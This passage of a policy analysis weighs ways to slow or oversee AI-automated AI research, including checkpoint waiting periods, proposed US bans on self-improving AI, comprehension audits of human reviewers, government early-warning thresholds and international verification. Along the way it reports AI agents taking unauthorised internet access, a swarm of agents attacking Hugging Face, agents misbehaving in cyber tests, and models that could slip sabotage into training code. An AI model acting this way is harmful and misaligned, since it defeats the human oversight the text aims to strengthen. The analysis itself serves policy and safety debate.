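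annawang's proposal would close both gaps by applying the wait to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. It could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. A checkpoint that the developer had not filed would never become available for research.

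#### Intermediate checkpoints

A looser rule could start the waiting period at any checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the one the company eventually uses. The company could then file a weak early version, wait 60 days, and use the much stronger final version without a further wait. Somebody would have to decide how similar the two were. Requiring a separate wait for every checkpoint avoids that decision, but if a company saved checkpoints weekly, its testers would have a new model to examine every week.

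annawang would still let a developer continue training a checkpoint during its wait. This permits some self-improvement, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. But banning it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Researchers would also accumulate better methods during the ban and could apply them all at once afterwards, which would undo some of the delay.

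#### What counts as a new model

Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release ten updates internally, each 5% better than the last by some measure, and claim that none was significant. Together they would make the model 63% better. annawang proposes comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so that small gains add up and eventually trigger a new wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

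Anthropic's rule applies to a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", but it isn't clear whether this means Anthropic's own frontier or the industry's. If it means the industry's, a company slightly behind its competitors could use each new model immediately. The rule also binds only Anthropic, so if the company sold a new model during the 14-day wait, a competitor could use it for research that Anthropic's staff were not allowed to do.

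#### Safety work and capability work

Many tasks serve both purposes. Fixing a security flaw in training software is security work, but if the new model also makes that software faster, it helps develop the next model. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself how to classify such tasks.

The exemption would give safety researchers a better model than their colleagues for two weeks, which would slightly ease the worry that safety research will fall behind. If safety's share of the computing power for AI-driven research jumped during every waiting period, staff might be abusing the exemption by relabelling capability work as safety work. That share was about 12% in one week of July.

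Embedded evaluators could check much of this from access records, which should show who used the new model and when, but they would have more trouble judging why it was used. Tech Trenches compares the 14-day rule to written instructions that a coding agent can ignore, as opposed to software that blocks the forbidden action. Anthropic could enforce the rule in a similar way by giving only its safety and security teams access to the new model, though it would still have to decide which projects those teams may work on.

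### Too little delay, or too much power

Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new essay, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He also objects that Anthropic recommends waiting 60 to 90 days but will not wait that long unless its competitors do too. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others do.

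Lifland supports the waiting period and sees the 14-day version as useful practice, but he wants a longer one. The AI Futures Project has also suggested allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to do AI research. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Representative Greg Casar wants an outright ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

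Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He also called the six-week pretraining delay "very substantial", because the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart and Chinese developers are rarely more than a year behind them.

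The argument about China is weaker than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow US companies so closely. A 126-day delay would use up more than half of the current lead if Chinese progress continued at the same speed, but Chinese developers would have fewer new US models and methods to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead by limiting automated research, but probably not all of it, which supports Amodei's wait and perhaps a longer one.

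Amodei's belief that companies can build AI safely is harder to assess. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why he holds it or how he would find out if he was wrong. thezvi also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If so, his objection is mainly to pausing while others continue; otherwise, he needs a much stronger argument that the technology is safe.

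Other critics think Amodei is asking for too much. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the plan relies on a regulator that nobody has made trustworthy. He also expects companies that can afford many lawyers to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that Anthropic and its associates control the institutions that would do the evaluating.

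A waiting period alone seems unlikely to entrench large companies. It would not apply to a start-up well behind the frontier, and a leader with a much better new model would lose more by waiting than a company with a small improvement. Testing and evaluation requirements are more likely to favour established companies, because small developers have less revenue to cover the cost. Hot Air is right to worry about close ties between evaluators and developers, but its claim of control is hard to reconcile with the fact that METR publicly rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research in the February risk report.

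Le Pogam's objection to the regulator is stronger, because an agency that can lengthen the wait "substantially" could use that power to punish a company it disliked or protect one it favoured. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for decisions to block models. Congress could also require such a process for extensions, cap the length of each one, and make the agency apply each extension to every frontier developer unless it published a reason for treating one differently.

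## Bills and declarations that would ban or bound self-improving AI

Chinese and Western scientists called for a stricter rule at the 2024 Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, more than two years before Amodei proposed his waiting period. Under their rule, AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that developers should observe this red line until somebody makes a strong case that AI research is safe without human oversight.

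The statement has no legal force, but several members of Congress have proposed bills with similar aims. A ban has to separate the research AI already does from the research it should never do alone. Three cases are useful for testing where each text draws the line:

- A coding assistant writes part of the training code for a new model, while a programmer directs it and reviews the result.
- An agent designs and runs experiments, and a person approves each one before it starts.
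- A system designs a successor, trains it and puts it to work without any person.

The red line permits the coding assistant and forbids the system that works alone, but it's less clear how it applies to the approved experiments. The scientists required both approval and assistance, so a company whose staff only signed forms would seem to have crossed the line. They didn't define how much assistance is enough, though, and a company could claim that keeping the servers running counts. They also didn't say what an approver has to know, or whether one approval can cover a year of experiments.

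The word "ability" is also ambiguous. A model that could train a successor on ten thousand chips can't do so on a laptop, so whether it has the ability depends on what its developer lets it use.

### Khanna's ban on self-improving AI

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced his Human Control Over AI Act in late September 2026 and gave CNBC a summary. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, relayed the summary without having seen the bill. The bill would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved it. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every frontier lab would report directly to it. In the long run this is closer to a licensing system than a prohibition, because developers could automate their research with the agency's approval.

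Khanna has given several descriptions of the AI he wants to ban. In a video on 12 September, he spoke of AI that can improve itself and exceed human capability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). Two weeks later, he told NBC that he meant AI that "isn't being trained anymore by human beings", and that nobody can build it yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. The summary of his bill covers models that recursively self-improve, as well as models that autonomously change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Common Dreams describes AI that can both improve itself and modify its objectives without human input.

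The television version would ban only the system that works alone. The version in the video would allow even that system until it exceeded human capability, when a ban might be much harder to enforce. The version with "and" would allow it if it trained better successors without changing its objectives.

The effect of the ban described in the bill's summary would depend mostly on how "recursively self-improve" is defined. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen at Anthropic. If a court adopted his usage, the ban would stop work that Anthropic does every day, perhaps including the coding assistant. By Khanna's own account, the ban would stop nothing at present. Almost all current automated research falls between these two readings.

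The phrase "improve itself" also fits AI research poorly. A model that trains a successor leaves its own weights unchanged, so its developer could argue that it had improved a different model. The developer could also have one model design the successor, a second train it and a third test it. The same model can be a coding assistant or work alone, depending on how the company uses it. A ban on a way of doing research, whichever models take part, would address the danger better than a ban on a kind of model.

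The summary includes criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. If a company ran a forbidden research loop with all its safeguards on and didn't release the resulting model, it would have broken the ban, but its employees might not have committed any of these crimes unless "deploy" includes internal use.

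### The superintelligence bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act avoids part of the definition problem by using a computing threshold. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, and both versions went to committee, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released.

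After the pause, developers would have to submit their plans to the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing the model publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Officials could learn early from these plans how a developer intends to use AI in its research, if the department asked for that information.

The pause would apply whether people or AI systems do the research, so a company whose staff wrote all their code by hand would also have to stop training frontier models. This makes the rule easier to enforce, because an inspector can count operations without judging how much a person contributed. But the pause would still allow much automated research. Staff could apparently keep using an already released coding assistant. An agent could run thousands of experiments on small models, and even a system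 that works alone could keep training successors, as long as each stayed below the threshold.

Like ARI's threshold, this one would go out of date as methods improved. At the normal rate in Anthropic's example, a developer that needs 10^25 operations today would need only about 3.3 × 10^24 a year later for an equally capable model. If algorithms instead improved 27-fold, which is what doubling the pace of progress would require, the developer would need only about 3.7 × 10^23. The department's secretary would adjust the threshold annually, which might be too slow. But methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers couldn't test them at full scale.

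The bill's permanent ban covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. It also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions.

Taken literally, the list would cover models already on sale. Any chatbot can write a convincing lie, and a coding assistant allowed to edit its own configuration files can modify some of its functions. The bill would therefore need to specify a minimum level of ability or danger. The list less clearly covers a system that trains its successor, because that system builds a new model without changing itself. But The Standard reports that the ban would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence,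 so it would probably apply to this system too.

Individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could be broken up, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Combining long prison sentences with loose definitions is a problem because engineers need to know beforehand whether an experiment is a crime. American courts can also refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand.

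Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill to ban superintelligence because he thinks it could go either extremely right or extremely wrong, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking the risk seriously but told Roll Call he wanted a "more measured approach".

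### Emergency powers and caps

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties, and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Under the draft, states could adopt stronger rules.

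The government could use such a power against any of the three cases without proving that a model had improved itself. But the danger from automated research may build up over several generations of models. If a flaw passes from each model to its successor and gets slightly worse each time, there may never be a point at which officials can call the danger immediate. They would also have to know about the flaw, which might be in a model that only the company's staff can use.

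According to King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, the FRONTIER Act would license independent organisations to judge whether each very large developer's safety framework is adequate. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Trahan's new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

A government could also bound automated research by limiting how fast capabilities grow or how many resources a developer puts into the research. A limit on growth would depend on measurements as uncertain as METR's, and a developer wouldn't know it had exceeded the limit until after it had trained the model.

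Inputs are easier to count in advance. Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposal by Lifland and others to cap the computing power that developers spend on capabilities research. If labour and computing power each had an exponent of one half, as in the earlier examples, halving the computing power for experiments would cut research to about 71% of its former rate. Doubling AI labour would restore the former rate. The cap would therefore have to tighten as agents improved, unless it also covered the chips that run the agents.

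The table shows how the different texts would treat the three cases. Several entries depend on wording that Congress could still change.

| Text | Coding assistant | Approved experiments | Successor built alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line | Permitted | Permitted if approval comes with assistance | Forbidden |
| Khanna's ban, Amodei's usage | Possibly banned | Probably banned | Banned |
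| Khanna's ban, as he described it on NBC | Permitted | Permitted | Banned |
| Superintelligence bill, during the pause | Permitted with a released model | Permitted below the threshold | Apparently permitted below the threshold |
| Superintelligence bill, permanent ban | Possibly banned as a precursor | Possibly banned as a precursor | Probably banned |
| SAFE AI Act, emergency power | Only if the danger is serious and immediate | Only if the danger is serious and immediate | Only if the danger is serious and immediate |

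None of these bills is likely to become law soon. Sanders plans to revive his when the new Congress meets in January. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* explains that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes to override a presidential veto. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. If they all voted for a ban, they would still need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. President Trump opposes binding rules, and The Standard notes that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before models are released, which is central to Khanna's plan.

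### When the required human only signs

A law can require human approval of experiments to keep an AI system from working alone, but ensuring that the reviewer assesses each experiment carefully is much harder. Suppose a researcher needs 20 minutes to assess an experiment. If an agent proposes 20 a day, she can assess them all in under seven hours. If it proposes 200, she has 2.4 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. She could still approve every one, and the company's records would show full human approval in both cases.

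She would have little reason to refuse. Refusing would delay her colleagues, and to justify it she would have to find a fault in work she hasn't had time to read. She could ask another model to check the experiments, but then she would be relying on AI to judge AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read what another has produced. Daniel Selsam, also of OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

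People can also lose the skills they need to review AI's work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and it did not significantly improve their efficiency on average.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of the same problem in open-source AI projects, studying 54,000 to 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. For changes with no detected AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%. But human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early 2024 rate for these changes, and to 36% for changes made with AI. For accounts that submit changes in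 bulk with automated tools, the review rate fell below 30%.

These figures suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, across nearly three times as much code. This calculation is rough because the figures cover different groups of people. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code had become longer and simpler, or that automated tools had already caught the small mistakes. Open-source projects also differ from frontier developers. Still, the study shows how a review rate can stay at 80% while each line of code gets less attention, which is a good reason not to judge oversight by counting approvals.

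### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it, and stopping the work if they don't. They know of no published scheme for overseeing frontier AI that makes progress depend on this.

The proposed "comprehension audit" starts when an auditor picks a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to the training recipe. The contribution may contain hundreds of code changes or the work of hundreds of agents, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it. The auditor studies the code, results and records without telling the team, then calls the responsible people to a meeting at short notice.

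The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last 90 minutes. The auditor asks what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails. Staff may use AI to find and display files, but they have to answer the questions themselves. They need a thorough understanding of the design, how the software behaves and the process that led to it, but only good familiarity with the results. They don't have to explain the causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands.

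Different people can answer different questions, as long as at least one person understands each important part. The auditor looks for evidence that somebody understood the work when the team approved it, because staff could otherwise study it just before the audit.

A team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. After a failure, the company has to stop developing the contribution and pause internal and external releases of any system that depends on it until the team has closed the gap. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to roll back the affected releases. A team can appeal, but the restrictions normally stay in force during the appeal. Bodkin and colleagues also want to protect individual employees from discipline or bad performance reviews after a failure, partly so that they don't hide what they don't know.

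A programmer who has properly reviewed her coding assistant's work should pass. A company that let a system build a successor on its own would fail, because no responsible person could explain the result. The approved experiments would pass or fail depending on the approver, who could probably explain them after assessing 20 a day but probably not after approving 200 a day with little scrutiny. None of the bills' reported definitions distinguishes between these two cases.

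Legislators who used this test would not have to define full automation, because a company would start failing audits well before it removed the last person from its research. They would still have to define adequate understanding, and much would depend on the auditor's judgement. Relying on that judgement seems acceptable for a temporary hold with a right of appeal, but not for a prison sentence.

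The audits would also keep research from moving faster than people can understand it. If ten researchers each needed two working days to understand a contribution, the team could properly approve at most 25 a week, however many its agents produced. Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review only as an addition to human review, since nobody has shown that it is reliable enough on its own. Some people will object that AI could eventually review AI's work better than humans can.

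### What the audits could miss

Auditors can examine only a sample of the work. If staff fail to understand a fraction *f* of contributions, the chance of finding at least one such failure in *n* random audits is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 17 audits, that chance is 99% if staff fail to understand 25% of contributions, but 58% if they fail to understand 5%. Reaching 99% in the second case takes 90 audits. Random audits are therefore much better at detecting a general decline in understanding than a single dangerous gap. If a company produced 1,000 contributions in a quarter, 17 random audits would have a 1.7% chance of including any particular one. Auditors could improve on this by looking for warning signs, such as large changes that nobody commented on.

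Understanding also doesn't guarantee safety. A researcher might explain the design of a training program perfectly and still miss a few lines that a model inserted to sabotage it. She might also understand exactly why a change makes a model more dangerous and make the change anyway. Companies would still need to monitor their agents and test their models.

Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a frontier developer, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading criteria are immature. They suggest a pilot in which a failure would not stop any work. Such a pilot would be a sensible way to test whether two auditors give the same team the same grade, but it wouldn't show whether a company would accept a failure that delayed an important model.

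Auditors who depend on a developer for money or access may also hesitate to fail it. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, but neither has agreed to have its staff tested. Khanna's bill would place auditors who report to a federal agency inside every frontier lab, and Congress could authorize them to conduct these audits without the developer's consent.

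## Government early warning and plans to slow development at set thresholds

An audit may find that nobody at a company understands its latest research, but that warning helps the public only if someone in government is ready to act on it. An early warning system has four parts: an indicator that tracks the danger, a threshold for alarm, a person with the authority to respond, and a response prepared in advance. For a town on a river, these might be a gauge, a marked danger level, an official who can order an evacuation, and an evacuation route.

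An indicator is of little use by itself. One OpenAI team noticed agents' unauthorized internet access weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack still happened.

### What the United States and Britain have

The US government gets some information from AI companies, but officials can't learn from it how fast a company's research is going. CAISI tests unreleased models when developers agree to it, and California's emergency office receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the August report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), also mentions a federal programme of 30-day early access to new models, which gives defenders time to patch software flaws before attackers can use the same models to find them.

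Federal law sets no threshold for automated research. The administration held back the release of GPT-5.6, but limiting research inside a company is a different matter. Jay Clayton's federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, can bring agencies together much faster than Congress can create a new agency, but it can't give itself the legal power to stop a company's research.

The president would also have to want a slowdown. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown Dario Amodei called for in September and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

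Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gives the country a source of early warning. One warning came in August, when the institute reported that agents had misbehaved during its cyber tests. IFP describes the incident as similar to the attack on Hugging Face but less involved. But Britain has no frontier AI law that sets a threshold for automated research or requires a minister to respond when a developer crosses one.

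IFP concludes that the US government lacks the institutions to track signs of full automation, advise political leaders and companies on them, and coordinate a response. It also finds that the government and the companies have not agreed on any guidelines for responding to an explosion in capabilities.

### How IFP would pace research

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter did not define "pace". Fist and colleagues take it to mean the capacity to limit the speed of automated AI research. Under their if-then plan, analysts would first identify the research activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff out of those activities. The resources could go to safety research, to making society more resilient against attacks, or to wider use of existing AI, for example by serving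 more customers.

Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. IFP wants to avoid daily jumps like the one in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos, and it thinks this leaves plenty of room for progress.

Suppose a developer uses 40,000 chips for automated capability research, half to run agents and half to run their experiments. After crossing a threshold, it moves 10,000 chips from each half to safety work and serving paying customers. If labour and computing power each have an exponent of one half, as in the earlier examples, and agents do nearly all the work, research slows to half its former rate (√½ × √½ = ½). The company loses less than it would in a pause because the chips it moves still do useful work.

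Some of the delay might be temporary, since revenue from the extra customers could buy more chips for research later. The resources could also go to the wrong place, such as capability work on other models, which is where most of them went when OpenAI restricted work on Astra. The plan would have to specify which work may receive the resources, as well as which work must lose them.

IFP proposes five criteria for any policy adopted now. It should:

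- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks of automated research prove unlikely;
- avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

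The fourth criterion is hard to satisfy with a threshold that companies measure for themselves. A company that tracks its research carefully will discover sooner than a careless competitor that it has crossed the threshold, and so will have to slow down first.

### The guidelines and the staff to write them

IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines that set the thresholds, with public input from American and foreign AI companies, suppliers such as Nvidia, and evaluators such as METR. The guidelines would also specify how much human oversight automated research needs, how to divide resources between capabilities and safety, and which research directions are less risky. They would include a plan for moving researchers and chips while keeping the companies commercially viable.

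IFP gives no numbers for the thresholds. It doesn't argue that current automation justifies a slowdown, and it doesn't ask the government or the companies to commit to the guidelines. Crossing a threshold would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources. IFP sees most of the value in having government and industry plan for the "day after" explosive growth begins. That is a reasonable way to start when nobody knows the right thresholds, but it would do more to prepare government and industry to act than to establish when they should.

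IFP expects managing an actual response to take much more than the 184 staff and $84 million a year it wants for CAISI. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, recommended $50 million to $100 million a year. IFP considers CAISI's position in government more important than its size. It wants CAISI to have direct access to a senior White House or cabinet official, and the authority to sign contracts with developers, for example to subsidise computing power for teams working on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend).

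The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would use CAISI's evaluations for biological risks, the Treasury would use them for financial risks, and other agencies would do the same in their own fields. The National Security Agency, the CIA and the FBI would form a joint group to watch Chinese developers and warn senior officials when their work posed an imminent risk. Without such a group, the US government would have to decide whether to slow its own companies while knowing very little about their main foreign competitors.

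### Amodei's checkpoints

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted to slow AI development immediately. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. He also wanted to slow down because he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

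Amodei asked companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He said that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law.

The capability checkpoints he favours are one way to set such a limit. They would hold back a model whose safety lagged behind its abilities. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, had earlier proposed that developers pause together when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Both schemes depend on testing a particular model, whereas IFP's thresholds apply to research activities. A model is easier to test than a research programme, but if testers examine only the finished model, months of poorly supervised AI research may already have gone into it.

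The proposals also differ on who should have authority. Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards while legislation is in progress, because passing laws can take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. IFP argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate a shift of resources across companies, agencies and markets. Companies could still develop and test thresholds quickly, and the government could adopt the ones that work.

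### Preparing for an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published in September, lists further measures that policymakers should consider. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Alan Chan, who also led the March paper on the fourteen metrics. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They think the evidence that this could happen is preliminary but strong enough to justify urgent preparation.

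| Aim | Measures |
|---|---|
| See how far automation has gone | Standard reports to governments and auditors on AI's share of research, efficiency gains, bottlenecks, oversight and incidents; outside tests before internal use; auditors or supervisors inside companies |
| Steer or slow it | Conditions for continued development, such as better monitoring, wider consultation or a limit on how much capabilities may rise in a given period; options to pause particular research workloads in data centres; isolated networks for some tests and uses; support for safety research and beneficial applications |
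| Reduce the risk of conflict | Incident sharing between countries; norms for reporting early signs; international agreements; clear policies on deterrence; war games |
| Adapt to its effects | Emergency plans for job losses, geopolitical instability and loss of control; AI tools for government within legal limits; access to AI for citizens who want to contest abuses; better medical defences |

The option to pause particular workloads fits IFP's plan well. An official could stop a group of agents from training a successor while the same data centre continued to serve hospitals and other customers. The operator would have to prepare for this, because it would need to know which chips were doing the research.

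Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare powers in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. Like IFP, they don't set the thresholds. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a precise, measurable definition of an intelligence explosion, so an emergency plan written today would have no clear trigger.

### What a delay costs

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow governments to Treebeard, a giant tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Delays matter more when AI progresses faster, because more changes in the same time. If progress runs at twice its old speed, a six-month delay allows as much progress as a year did before. Officials who planned for six months of progress at the old rate would instead face a year's worth.

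| Source of delay | Longest delay | Progress at double speed | Progress at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice within four business days | About 6 days | 12 days | 2 months |
| Quarterly report, due 40 days after the quarter ends | About 4.3 months | 8.7 months | 3.6 years |
| Six months of institutional delay | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| Law that takes effect after 18 months | 18 months | 3 years | 15 years |

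Suppose a company's automation jumps on the first day of a quarter. The quarter lasts about 92 days and the company has another 40 days to file its quarterly report, so officials may not learn of the jump for about 132 days. They then have to read the report and decide what to do. Quarterly reports are good for following trends, but a warning system also needs rapid notices like the ones ARI proposes.

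The 18-month delay is realistic, since annual audits under Illinois's frontier AI law start almost exactly 18 months after its signing. If AI progress doubled in speed, the first auditors would examine systems that were three years more advanced, at the old pace, than those that existed when the governor signed the law.

The simple calculation assumes a constant speed. Chan and colleagues estimate what could happen if AI did all the research and each improvement sped up the next. In their model, progress accelerates if λ, which measures how much extra research labour helps, is larger than β, which measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Historical data from three areas of AI research give averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these averages, each doubling of software quality makes progress about 1.31 times as fast (2^0.39), so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

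If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. A law passed at the start with an 18-month delay would take effect about a month after the ninth doubling.

On the same figures, the pace doubles after about nine and a half months. If officials noticed immediately but took six months to respond, progress over those six months would equal about a year and a half at the old rate. Because the pace would keep rising, this is more than the year's worth they would see if it stayed at double. They would then have only about seven weeks before the pace reached ten times today's.

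The calculation is useful for stress-testing a warning system but is a poor basis for a forecast, because it assumes full automation, which hasn't happened, and ignores shortages of data and of computing power for experiments. In two of the three research areas, the 90% range for λ/β also includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. But a government can't rely on the slower outcome, and the calculation is a strong argument for passing a law early, with its strictest duties taking effect only when a developer crosses a threshold. The only delay would then be the time needed to notice the crossing and make a decision.

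### False alarms and late ones

A sensitive indicator's alarms will often be false if the event is rare. Suppose a dangerous acceleration has a 2% chance of starting in any quarter, and an indicator detects 90% of real cases but also raises a false alarm in 10% of ordinary quarters. Over 100 quarters, it would produce on average 1.8 real alarms and 9.8 false ones, so about one alarm in six would be real.

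Ordering every developer to slow down after every alarm would be expensive, and officials would probably start to ignore the alarms. They could first take a cheaper step, such as sending examiners or requiring weekly reports. If the examiners ran a second check with the same error rates as the first, and its errors were independent, about 62% of the alarms it confirmed would be real. In practice, the two checks might share some benchmarks and so make the same mistakes.

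The second check also takes time. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. If progress were twice as fast, those eleven weeks would bring as much progress as 22 weeks at the old rate. Examiners who already work inside the companies could do the check much faster, which is one of the better arguments for IFP's plan to station CAISI staff there.

A late alarm could be much worse than a false one. A company that slows down unnecessarily loses money and delays useful products, but it can speed up again. Chan and colleagues warn that the "window for action may close" once an intelligence explosion begins. A late alarm may also lead to bad policy. IFP expects that politicians who face visible harm and have no plan will choose badly designed or draconian measures, and cites the proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. Early thresholds should therefore be low and trigger cheap, reversible steps,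 while an order to slow research should require stronger evidence.

### Whether the thresholds would hold

Critics can reasonably expect that whoever sets a threshold will move it once a developer gets close, since Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause just as it was becoming hard to rule out that a threshold had been crossed. Some changes are justified, because a threshold based on an obsolete benchmark is useless, and Anthropic's later rewording cleared up real ambiguities. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is justified when the company that wrote it also benefits from it.

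A government has similar temptations. It may not want to slow its leading companies during a race with China or just before an election. It wouldn't have to move the threshold to avoid acting, because under IFP's guidelines officials could consider moving resources, decide against it, and still have followed the guidelines.

Congress could make this harder by requiring CAISI to publish each threshold and have an independent reviewer approve any change. The old threshold would apply until the new one took effect. When a developer crossed a threshold, a named official would have two weeks to act or publish reasons for not acting, though the official could still make a bad decision.

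Officials could also abuse thresholds to favour one company. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could let a government slow research at all the others. A published threshold that applied equally to all frontier developers would give a company grounds to challenge such treatment in court. Companies have much less protection when officials hold back their models without giving criteria.

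## Verifying an international limit on automated AI research

A government that slows its own developers at a threshold will want evidence that foreign developers are slowing down too. Its courts can enforce a domestic limit or ban, but they have little power over a data centre in another country. IFP thinks a reliable international agreement today would probably require intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

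The parties to an agreement would have to verify where the AI chips are, what they are running, and whether AI systems are using them to do AI research. Detecting the research is the hardest part because a computation's purpose leaves almost no physical trace. A research agent that writes training code and a customer's agent that writes payroll software both run as inference, in which a trained model produces output. They can use the same model on the same chips and differ only in the content of the requests.

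The agents' experiments are easier to detect because many involve training a model. But a useful experiment can be small. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), among the most detailed studies of the subject, considers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. That scope excludes an experiment that uses a few chips for an afternoon, even though thousands of such experiments can add up to a research programme.

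### A site that hides 5% of its work

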